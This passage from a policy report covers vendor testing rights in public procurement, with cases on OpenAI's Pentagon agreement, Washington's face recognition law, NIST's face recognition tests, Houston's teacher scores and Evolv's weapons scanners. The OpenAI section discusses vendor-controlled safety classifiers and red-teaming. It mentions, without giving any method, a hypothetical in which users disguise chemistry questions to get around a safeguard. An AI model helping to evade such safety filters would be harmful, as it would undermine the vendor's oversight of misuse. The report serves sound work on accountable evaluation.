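The break also created more testing work. Tillipman notes that Claude was already running on classified networks through the contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System, and that commanders reportedly depended on it. Every replacement needs its own evaluation for the same tasks. By May 1 the Pentagon had classified-network deals with seven other companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, according to AP's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026).

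### OpenAI's control of its own filters

OpenAI reached its classified-network agreement on February 27, the day of Hegseth's public break with Anthropic, and published parts of it. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To prevent these uses, OpenAI relies more on its own technical control than on the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the filters, monitors and other safeguards around the model. Engineers with security clearances also work with the government's users.

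OpenAI says this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, "including running and updating classifiers", which are programs that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. This reverses the usual independent evaluation, since the seller is checking the customer. OpenAI has a good reason to want this, because a promise about surveillance means little if the company can't see how the customer uses the product. But the published terms don't give the department a matching right to check the classifiers.

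The department can evaluate a system whose filters OpenAI may change at will, but each result holds only for the configuration tested. Suppose Army planners send the system 2,000 supply requests on a Monday and it answers all but three. On Thursday OpenAI learns that people elsewhere are using harmless-looking chemistry questions to get around a safeguard, and it tightens a classifier. The following week the system blocks questions about moving fuel and ammunition. The model is the same, so the version number in the Army's records is still correct, but the planners can no longer use Monday's result to predict which requests the system will answer.

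The department could deal with this while leaving OpenAI in control of the filters. It would need an identifier for each filter configuration, notice on the day of a change, and a record of whether the model or a filter caused each refusal. It could then use small nightly checks to decide when to run a fuller test. OpenAI could still close a dangerous gap immediately, which it could not do if the filters were frozen. The cleared engineers could help trace faults, but they work for the vendor, so they should not grade the answers.

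A model is easier to test when it is installed where the vendor cannot reach it, because nothing changes until the customer installs an update. OpenAI refused to allow such installations on devices in the field, saying they could make autonomous weapons possible. It also declined to supply models without safeguards or to remove "key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". The department may therefore be unable to compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without the safeguards.

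The agreement allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Testing is lawful, so the department can reasonably argue that it may send in its own questions and score the replies. But the right to use the system doesn't oblige OpenAI to help with testing, for instance by handing over logs or keeping a version running. Red-teaming is even harder because a tester who tries to make the system plan illegal surveillance looks just like a user who wants illegal surveillance, and OpenAI could use its discretion over its safeguards to block both.

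Tillipman asks what happens when OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use, since one term promises the department every lawful use and another leaves the safeguards to OpenAI. The published text contains no answer. She cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told employees he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". This suggests that the arrangement depends more on goodwill than on a settled rule. Measuring refusals would at least show how often the conflict arises. If the filters block one lawful request in 10,000, the parties can handle each case by telephone, but one in 50 would call for new contract terms.

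Her wider criticism is that the government is making military AI policy through private agreements that bind only the parties who sign them. Two of her points apply to testing rights. First, other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which sets out how disputes over ordinary federal contracts are resolved. If a company turned testers away, the department would have only the remedies it had negotiated, and these are not public. Second, where a model reaches users through an integrator, as Claude did through Palantir, a private agreement between the two companies may determine what the department can do with it. Even a strong testing clause in Anthropic's own 2025 agreement might not have covered the copy of Claude that commanders were using.

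The Pentagon answers critics of its "any lawful use" policy by arguing that elected officials and the law should decide how the country fights, and that a commander can't rely on software that its maker might restrict in the middle of an operation. In a January 12 speech quoted by the legal site LexBlog, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." This is a serious argument against letting vendors veto operations. It also supports strong testing terms, because commanders need to know beforehand when a system will refuse.

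### Defense rules on testing before use

OpenAI's published terms contain one sentence about testing. It cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The tests must show that the systems "perform as intended in realistic environments". The sentence requires the department to test the systems but doesn't grant it the access to do so. OpenAI also maintains that the contract holds the department to the weapons policies in force at signing. If that is right, OpenAI could insist on the January 2023 testing standard even if the Pentagon later relaxed it. Tillipman cautions that nobody can judge how this restriction works without the full agreement.

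The directive requires realistic testing of a weapon before fielding and new testing after changes, including checks that a software update has not damaged existing safety features. If OpenAI's filters were part of such a weapon, each update to them could require another round of testing. But the directive is about weapons, and it usually won't cover a language model that summarizes intelligence or proposes targets for a person to approve, which are the more likely uses of a cloud service.

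A separate statute requires operational testing of major defense programs before full production, and largely bars the contractor's employees from conducting the tests on major systems. Such testing is close to this report's definition of independent evaluation, but a prototype agreement for a commercial model does not ordinarily trigger the requirement. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved the staff of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees such testing.

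Hegseth's January memo set up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. This makes the difference between a statute and a department policy more important, because a program office could ask the board to waive an internal testing rule but not an act of Congress. The board also could not cancel a right that the department had already written into a signed contract, although officials could decide not to use it.

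Congress has started to fill the gap for models that are not weapons. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act ordered the Pentagon to set up a team on AI model assessment and gave it until June 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses. OpenAI's prototype agreement is due to end that same month, so the framework will probably come too late to affect testing under it, but it could still affect the terms of the department's next agreements.

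## Washington State's requirement that face recognition vendors allow testing

Washington State wrote its testing requirement into law, whereas the Pentagon and GSA had to obtain their testing terms through negotiation or a standard clause. The legislature passed the act, SB 6280, in March 2020. Since July 1, 2021, it has required state and local agencies that deploy face recognition to have their vendors make independent testing possible. Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* described the act as the first state or national law devoted entirely to limits on the technology.

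A face recognition system compares two pictures and scores how similar they are. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it checks a face against one known person, as at a passport gate. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a whole database or watchlist. In both cases, someone has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives, where the system misses a genuine match, but more false positives, where it matches two different people.

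### What the statute requires

The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition* makes agencies require their providers to offer a programming interface "or other technical capability" for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests". The tests may cover accuracy and unfair differences in performance between groups, such as those defined by race, skin tone, gender, age or disability. Because the law places this duty on the agency, the vendor's obligation comes from its contract with the agency.

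The statute doesn't say who may test. A university, a newspaper or a rival company could claim to be independent, and a vendor could reply that their tests were not "legitimate" or "reasonable", since the law defines none of these words. An agency can avoid this argument by naming acceptable testers in its contract. The law doesn't define "provider" either, so it may be unclear who must allow testing when a company builds police software around another company's matching algorithm.

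The vendor also chooses the form of the interface. An interface that returns similarity scores lets testers work out the errors at any threshold, including the one the police use, while one that returns only "match" or "no match" limits them to the vendor's chosen threshold. Vendors need not disclose proprietary data or provide access in a way that increases the risk of cyberattacks, but they "bear the burden of minimizing these risks", so a vendor would struggle to justify offering no interface. Testers get black-box access, and they have to find their own photographs because the law doesn't require the agency to supply any.

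If a test finds "material unfair performance differences", the provider has 90 days from receiving the results to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020) describes a stronger duty, saying that the provider must mitigate the differences within 90 days. The statute sets no target for the improvement and requires no second test, so a provider could carry out its plan and still have much the same performance gap between groups.

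The tester must also give the vendor its methods and data in enough detail for "full reproduction". That is fair to a vendor accused of bias, which needs to check for mistakes in the test. But the tester then needs new photographs to check whether the vendor's fix worked. People who volunteered their faces for a university study may also object to a company receiving their photographs. GSA's March draft did the opposite and kept the government's test questions secret.

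The testing requirement may also take effect too late. Before it buys or uses a system, an agency must publish an accountability report that gives the false match rate and explains how it will deal with independently determined error rates above 1 percent. It must also require vendors to disclose any complaints or reports of bias. But the duty to provide a testing interface applies to an agency that "deploys" a system, so a bidder could refuse access before the purchase, when the agency most needs independent figures.

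A separate section requires the agency itself to test face recognition "in operational conditions" before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, jobs or criminal justice. The section doesn't specify what to measure or what result is good enough, but it does require the agency to follow all of the developer's guidance.

Several important uses fall outside the law:

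- systems that a federal rule requires, or that an agency runs with a federal partner to carry out a mandate from Congress;
- identity checks on travelers at airports and seaports, in association with a federal agency;
- the state licensing department's matching of driver's license photographs;
- unlocking a device, and blurring faces in police recordings before release.

Contracts in force on July 1, 2021 are exempt from the accountability report until they are renewed or extended, but they are not exempt from the testing duty. The chapter sets no penalty for an agency that leaves the testing term out of its contract or for a vendor that ignores the term.

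### The fight over the bill and the record since

Amazon and Microsoft, both based near Seattle, took different positions on third-party testing. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Amazon had asked the sponsor of an earlier bill to change its testing requirement, among other provisions. Microsoft lobbied for that bill, and its president, Brad Smith, compared opposing such tests to "an automobile company objecting to testing of airbags". Microsoft later argued that customers can't reward accurate products if nobody can measure their accuracy. It also had influence over the result, since Joe Nguyen, one of the legislators it thanked for the 2020 law, was a Microsoft employee. The requirement was probably easy for Microsoft to meet, because a company that sells face recognition over the internet already has an interface that testers can use.

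Amazon made the substantive complaint that researchers who found errors in its product had either tested it improperly or used thresholds below those it recommended for police work. Testers can answer the second point by reporting results at several thresholds, but it is more important to know which threshold the police actually use.

The Washington State Legislature's *SHB 1654*, a rival bill, would have kept restrictions on government use until the attorney general certified the results of independent tests. The tests had to cover the five most common systems "under operational conditions" and show no statistically significant variation in accuracy between groups. This would have made testing a condition of wider use instead of optional. The standard was flawed, though, because a small test often fails to find a significant difference even when a large one exists.

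There is little public sign that anyone has used the right that the legislature did create, and no known published test relied on it. The state's technology agency, WaTech, at least considered a purchase. In August 2023, its director announced in *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (Kehoe, 2023) that WaTech might offer optional face or voice recognition to people logging in to state services. He promised to follow the law's accountability rules if the agency went ahead with face recognition. WaTech also covered the testing duty in its training slides, *Facial Recognition* (2023). According to the slides, state agencies send their notices and reports to a state technology board, which must post them. Local agencies file with their own councils or commissions, so no single list shows every system in use.

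Part of the reason may be that the market shrank before the law took effect. MRSC, a research service for Washington's local governments, noted in 2020 that Amazon, IBM, Google and Microsoft had said they would not supply face recognition to police departments. King County, which includes Seattle, voted 9–0 in 2021 to stop its sheriff and other county offices from using the technology, as Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff, country offices* reported. The law's exemptions also excluded other systems that would likely have been tested, and the law neither assigns anyone to run tests nor funds them.

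The legislature appears not to have amended the testing section since enacting it in 2020. The history note in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050 Performance differences across subpopulations* lists only the 2020 act, and Counsel Stack's *Washington § 43.386.050* (2026) opens with the same words as the legislature's text.

### How the federal government tests face recognition software

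The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested far more face recognition software than anyone has under Washington's law, and it does so without a purchase contract. Developers volunteer. NIST formerly called the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now calls its recognition part the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, but NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page updated in 2025, says that the procedures for taking part did not change. They work as follows:

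1. The developer signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), accepting that NIST will publish its results under its own name.
2. It packages its matching software, already trained, as a compiled library that fits NIST's interface. It runs the library on a few validation images and includes the output.
3. It encrypts the package so that only NIST can open it, and signs it digitally to prove where it came from.
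4. NIST runs the same validation images on its own computers and checks that the output is identical. This shows that the software works as it did for the developer. It is not a test of accuracy.
5. NIST measures the software's speed and sends it back if it is too slow.
6. NIST runs the full evaluation on photographs that the developer has never seen. GCN (2018) listed visa photos, mugshots, webcam images and selfies among them, and reported that NIST runs the algorithms millions of times.
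7. NIST publishes the error rates and updates its comparison with other developers' products.

This sealed submission protects the vendor because NIST receives compiled software, not source code. NIST promises to keep the software confidential, to use it only for the agreed test and corrections to it, and not to share it without permission. NIST holds a working copy of the trained model, which most vendors of large language models would be reluctant to hand over, but it studies only the software's output.

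NIST protects the test photographs by keeping them in-house. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that the software may not contact any server or adapt itself to the images it processes. If NIST catches the software trying to open a connection, NIST stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports. Developers may submit only once every four months, partly because a company that submitted new versions daily could use the published scores to tune its software to the hidden photographs. A buyer testing a hosted chatbot can't protect its questions this way.

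### Differences between demographic groups

NIST says its largest published study of group differences, from 2019, used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though others did much better. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that NIST identified six suppliers whose search algorithms had undetectable differences in false positives. The association represents the industry, but the point is sound. A buyer needs results for the specific product it is buying, because an average over all vendors hides the best and worst results.

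NIST now publishes such results for each one-to-one algorithm in *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025. It divides people by sex, five age groups and five regions of birth, and gives each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates among these groups and the ratio between them. The comparisons pair different people of the same sex, age group and region, which makes the test hard because such people are more likely to look alike.

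The two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on how the picture was taken. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera fixed at one height catches very tall or short people at a bad angle. False positive rates vary between groups even in excellent photographs, which can happen when the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group. A police force can reduce false negatives with better cameras, but it usually needs the vendor to fix the differences in false positives.

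### Why a good NIST result may not hold on the street

NIST's agreement allows a developer to submit software that it doesn't sell or use in any product. Even if the submission matches a product, a police force may be running a version of that product from several years ago. Grother, who leads the NIST tests, lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk in slides that include results up to 2026. A force that wants to rely on a NIST score needs written confirmation from its vendor that the installed version is the one NIST tested.

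The threshold and the size of the database can change the result even more. For its table of false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match. A police search makes many comparisons at once. NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* gives a model for the majority of search algorithms, those that compare the face with each entry in turn. If the false match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is:

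1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

At NIST's rate, searching for a person among 1,000 others of the same sex, age group and region has about a 3 percent chance of producing a false match. For a group with ten times that rate, the chance is 26 percent. Real databases are more mixed, which lowers both figures, and a police force would normally choose a stricter threshold for searches. But each force sets its own threshold, so NIST's table can't show which one it uses.

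Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an installed system for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) examined NEC software that scans passing crowds for people on a watchlist. The laboratory used about 400 volunteers and a reference set of about 178,000 face images. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognized 89 percent of the volunteers it should have found. It gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000.

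At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds Black people had significantly more of them. The result at 0.6 is weaker evidence because false alerts were so rare. At a rate of one in 6,000, 60,000 people walking past would produce only about ten false alerts across all the groups.

The laboratory later tested a different product, which British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. At a low threshold, searches produced false positives for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share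 of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent.

These figures also show that Washington's 1 percent trigger can miss a high false positive rate within a group. If 90 percent of the people searched for were white, 5 percent Asian and 5 percent Black, the overall false positive rate would be about 0.5 percent, and an agency that looked only at the overall rate would not have to explain it. An agency should apply the 1 percent limit to each group separately, at the threshold its officers use.

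Washington's law doesn't require anyone to carry out a test like the British ones. The vendor's interface allows independent tests, but it might not run the version the agency has installed. The agency's own operational test needn't involve outsiders. A contract could let an outside laboratory test the installed software with the agency's cameras, watchlist and threshold, and repeat the test whenever the agency changes any of them.

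## Teacher scores and weapons scanners that school districts could not check

Washington's law at least requires agencies to obtain testing access from their face recognition vendors. Houston's school district had no such access to the software that scored its teachers. The district used the scores to decide which teachers kept their jobs, but SAS, the private software company that calculated them, refused to show it the code. School districts that bought weapons scanners from Evolv, a security company, were in a better position to test them because they had the machines in their own buildings. But Evolv paid for the best-known test of those scanners and helped to revise it.

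### How Houston scored its teachers

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, Houston rated teachers partly on how much their students' standardized test scores improved. SAS's Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) to get an index, and teachers with an index below −2 were placed in the lowest of five categories.

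Suppose a teacher's students fell 4 points short of average growth. With a standard error of 2.01, the teacher's index would be −1.99, which is in the second-lowest category. With a standard error of 1.99, it would be −2.01, which is in the lowest. A small mistake in the data or the code could therefore change a rating.

Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. In 2012 the school district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The local teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014.

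### What Houston could and could not verify

The district did not check the scores it received from SAS or hire anyone else to check them. It gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's instruction they were responsible for. A teacher could use the list to spot a child who had never been in the class. But nobody could recalculate a score from it, because each score also depended on the results of other students across the state. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

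The district told teachers that correcting a known mistake in one score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

The teachers also asked for SAS's code through the usual legal routes, in the lawsuit and under the state's public records law. The district replied that it did not have the code, which SAS kept as a trade secret, and a public body can't be required to release information that its vendor never provided.

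### The ruling and the settlement

The Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law, and most of the union's members had contracts that counted as property. Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge, relied on a 1982 appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory no longer had their urine samples, so the controllers could not have the samples retested, and the appeals court held that due process entitled them to a test of their own. Smith concluded that teachers facing dismissal were entitled to test the accuracy of their scores.

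The district argued that the teachers' constitutional rights did not entitle them to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but wrote that if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

Smith refused the district's request to decide this claim without a trial, so his decision was not a final judgment. He ruled for the district on the teachers' other three claims, that the scores were irrational, too vague and a form of unequal treatment. He said governments may use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. The teachers' victory therefore concerned whether anyone could check SAS's calculations, not whether a correctly calculated score identifies good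 teachers. A district that wants evidence on the second question has to ask for it in the contract.

The two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test, according to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the union's national parent. The district also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reprints a union statement saying that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

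### A right to replicate the scores

Houston lacked a contractual right to data and replication. Such a right would have covered the test results behind every score, the equations and decision rules, and a way to run the software, all under a confidentiality agreement. An exemption for trade secrets, like the one in GSA's June draft, would have defeated its purpose.

The right would also have had to cover experts working for the teachers. If only the district had audited the scores, in private, a dismissed teacher would still have had no way to check hers independently. The contract also needed a fixed price for correcting mistakes, so that the district had no financial reason to leave a wrong score in place.

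SAS might have offered a compromise like NIST's sealed submissions, in which an expert runs compiled software without seeing the source code. The expert could have checked whether the right data produced the reported score, but might not have found a mistake in the code itself. If SAS had refused even that, the district would at least have learned before signing that it could not safely use the scores to dismiss people.

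But Houston probably would not have used such a right. The district could have hired an outsider to check its class lists and its own students' results without seeing any of SAS's secrets, but it didn't. It also judged principals partly on whether the district met its goal for removing low-scoring teachers, which gave them little reason to question a low score.

### The test that Evolv paid for

Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Evolv advertised that its AI could tell weapons from phones and keys, so visitors wouldn't have to empty their pockets. Operators can adjust the sensitivity. A higher setting catches more weapons but also stops more people who aren't carrying any.

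Outsiders had trouble testing these claims. IPVM, a research group that covers security equipment, usually buys a product on the open market to test it. But only Evolv supplied the scanners, and it would not let IPVM test them, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology*.

In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express weapons scanner at a soccer match in Columbus, Ohio. Its public report in March 2022 gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv presented this as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party" and pointed out that it had not chosen the three evaluators, all experienced security professionals.

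IPVM later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft agreement that names Evolv as the paying sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two of the center's luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. The report went through at least 14 drafts and ended up as a full version that Evolv controlled and a shorter one for the public.

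| Subject | Full report or earlier draft | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | 53% detected overall, none of certain types; score of 1.3 out of 3 | Only an average of 2.7 across eight metal-detection tests |
| Very small pistols | 92% detected | Included in the same average |
| Metals without iron, such as aluminum | An evaluator's comment that the scanner could not detect them | No comment |
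| Laptops, umbrellas and similar items | Not tested; "will produce false alerts" | Not tested; "may produce false alerts" |
| Evaluators' advice | Full transparency to potential customers about knives | No such advice |

The samples were small. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that the scanner missed large knives on 42 percent of 24 walkthroughs, or about ten times. It detected the small pistol 92 percent of the time and missed it twice, which implies about 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the true miss rate for the pistol could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent. An evaluator also noted that the scanner had caught every pistol until the testers made the task harder, so its detection rate under the harder conditions was lower than 92 percent.

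The overall score of 2.84 hid these weaknesses because it averaged 41 items. IPVM found that an icon warning of a lost connection counted as much as detecting knives. If all 41 items had equal weight, a score of zero for knives would have lowered the average only to 2.81.

NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly. It said the tracked changes were a way to collect feedback and that evaluators approved any changes to their own comments. It also said its exercises lack the controls needed for "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had called this one a validation. Evolv said it never asked for changes to the scores. However, IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the audible alarm, though NCS4 kept the score.

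Evolv's main defense was that a public list of what its scanners miss would show people how to get past them. That concern is reasonable, and the BBC chose not to name the knives, but it doesn't justify leaving the overall detection rate for knives out of the public report or withholding the full results from a school district that is about to buy.

### Who should own a test report

Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina had spent about $16.5 million with Evolv, according to WCNC Charlotte. Neither the district nor the company would say when Evolv had disclosed the full test results. The district said it knew of the scanner's strengths and shortcomings by August 2022, four months after the first installations. Columbus City Schools told a local station it had not received the test report before it bought its scanners, although the test had taken place in Columbus.

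If the buyers had commissioned the test and owned the report, Evolv could not have decided what to leave out. At IPVM's estimated price, an equivalent test would have cost Charlotte about an eighth of one percent of what it spent on the scanners. A district that doesn't commission its own test can require bidders to disclose every test of the product, who paid for each one and who set the criteria. It should also get the full report directly from the tester. Evolv told the BBC that a British government body had tested its scanners, but the Home Office would not confirm this. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reported that Evolv reworded its claims about British testing in 2024 to "better reflect the process taken".

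Columbus might have obtained the full report by asking for it. Evolv's announcement of the results invited readers to request the report, and the company told WCNC Charlotte that customers could see such results if they asked. A disclosure term would have helped a district that didn't know what to request, but someone there would still have had to read more of the report than the score of 2.84.

### Alarms and missed weapons in schools

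In October 2022 a student at a school in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Express scanner. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, which produced a false alarm rate of 50 percent, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's summary doesn't give the number of scans that figure is based on. Utica removed the scanners later that year.

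*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* has better numbers for Dorchester County, Maryland, from seven months of results that Cera and Koppelman obtained through a public records request. (Their publisher's investment affiliate held Evolv shares at the time.) The scanners gave alerts on 33,515 of 145,460 scans, or about 23 percent. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, one for every 272 alerts. If each search took 30 seconds, staff spent about 280 hours searching people who had no weapon.

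A district might accept that trade-off to find 123 weapons. But neither Dorchester's figures nor Charlotte's include a detection rate, because nobody knows how many weapons got through. Charlotte's district found 31 guns on its campuses in 2021–22 and only three during the part of the following school year covered by WCNC Charlotte. Students may have stopped bringing guns because of the scanners, which would be a large benefit, or the scanners may have missed some. A district has to send known weapons through its own scanners to tell which explanation is right.

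### Testing scanners at the school door

Some districts did run such tests. The safety director of a district in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that he had law enforcement officers carry "every weapon imaginable" through the scanners, and that certain small knives could pass at lower settings. Rio Rancho's schools in New Mexico test their scanners routinely. Neither account includes counts of detections and misses, but both show that a district can test its scanners without the vendor's secrets, which Houston could not do with its teacher scores.

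These buyers needed a contract that attached consequences to test results. Under an acceptance test clause, a district pays, or commits for several years, only after the product passes an agreed test on its premises. The clause would have to specify the weapons used, the number of attempts, the sensitivity setting and the error rates that count as a pass.

If a scanner detects a share *p* of weapons, its chance of catching all *n* weapons in a test is *p*^*n*. A district that wants to be 95 percent confident that the scanner catches at least 95 percent of a certain type of knife needs 59 attempts without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. After 24 attempts without a miss, the district could be 95 percent confident only that the scanner catches at least about 88 percent.

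False alarms are easier to measure. If 500 students walk through with their usual bags, the district can estimate a rate like Dorchester's to within about four percentage points. It has to run both tests at the same setting. Otherwise a vendor could pass the weapons test at high sensitivity and the false alarm test at low sensitivity, and the school would never get both results at once. The district should also repeat the tests after major updates, since Evolv's *Form 10-K* for 2025 says that customers receive new detection algorithms as software updates.

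### The FTC's order and its aftermath

On November 26, 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. Evolv had claimed, among other things, that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In its complaint, as quoted by EFF, the FTC called Evolv's insistence that Express was not a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal.

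A court approved the settlement on December 5. The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence. Under the order, schools that had signed contracts between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, could cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice, unless they had bought 15 or more scanners, added scanners more than 45 days after first using them, or run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying.

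The FTC presumably reasoned that a school with a long pilot had a chance to discover any problems. Staff notice false alarms during a pilot because they have to deal with them every morning, but they won't discover missed weapons unless someone deliberately carries weapons through. The order doesn't require Evolv to give buyers its full test reports or let outsiders test its scanners.

Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv said that the case concerned past marketing, that the FTC had not challenged the technology's basic effectiveness, and that Evolv had always encouraged customers to test independently.

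Only five of the 65 eligible school customers canceled, giving up 24 of the 237 scanners covered, according to Evolv (2025). Four others bought more. Some that stayed were probably satisfied, and administrators who spoke to Cera and Koppelman praised the scanners. Others may have had no replacement ready. In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle investors' claims that it had misled them about its product and testing, among other matters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). It kept growing, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of that year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

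### Sharing results with other districts

Evolv offered the full NCS4 report to customers and prospective customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a district that had read it could not freely share it with the next buyer. A contract could let a district share any test results, including the vendor's, with other public bodies that agree to keep the sensitive details secret. This would not create the public blueprint that Evolv worried about. The contract could also let the district publish detection and false alarm rates for broad types of object, without naming the specific models that the scanner misses.

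Sharing test procedures and results would help small districts most. A district with three scanners may have no one who can design a test, but it could reuse the work of a larger neighbor that has the same scanner at the same setting. It would then need only a short test to confirm that its own machines perform similarly. The larger district would still have to run the first test and record missed weapons as carefully as detected ones, which is uncomfortable after telling parents that the scanners keep their children safe.

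## Model contract clauses and what signed contracts contain

A small school district probably can't draft its own acceptance clause, but it can copy and adapt the model clauses that several governments and professional groups publish. The European Union's set has the most developed audit right. A model clause binds a vendor only if the vendor signs a contract that includes it, and the contracts that American states have signed contain few terms of this kind.

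### The EU's audit right

The EU clauses grew out of standard terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms. Jeroen Naves, of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken, prepared the first EU draft, which the European Commission (2023) published for public buyers. The current version dates from February 2025. *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still listed that version in May 2026. One text covers high-risk systems, and a light version covers the rest. Both are voluntary, and each carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and not the Commission's official position.

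The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) let a buyer audit the supplier once per calendar year or in relation to any "Substantial Modification" of the system. The buyer may appoint an independent auditor. The supplier must provide all the information the buyer requires, make its staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer then writes a report, may publish the conclusions, and sets a reasonable deadline for repairing any defects. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The right to publish goes well beyond Vought's memorandum.

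The buyer pays its own auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but it owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds a breach. Suppose the auditor charges €40,000 and the supplier's staff time costs €15,000. The buyer pays €55,000 if the audit finds no breach and €40,000 if it finds one. The supplier can't stall by disputing the fee, because a dispute doesn't suspend its other duties. The clause doesn't distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones, so a supplier could fairly ask that only a material breach cancel the fee.

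The article has two weaknesses for an evaluator. It describes an inspection of the supplier, and its list of duties doesn't mention a test account, a programming interface or permission to send the system thousands of questions. An auditor could argue that "all information" includes the system's answers, but adding a sentence that grants test access would be safer.

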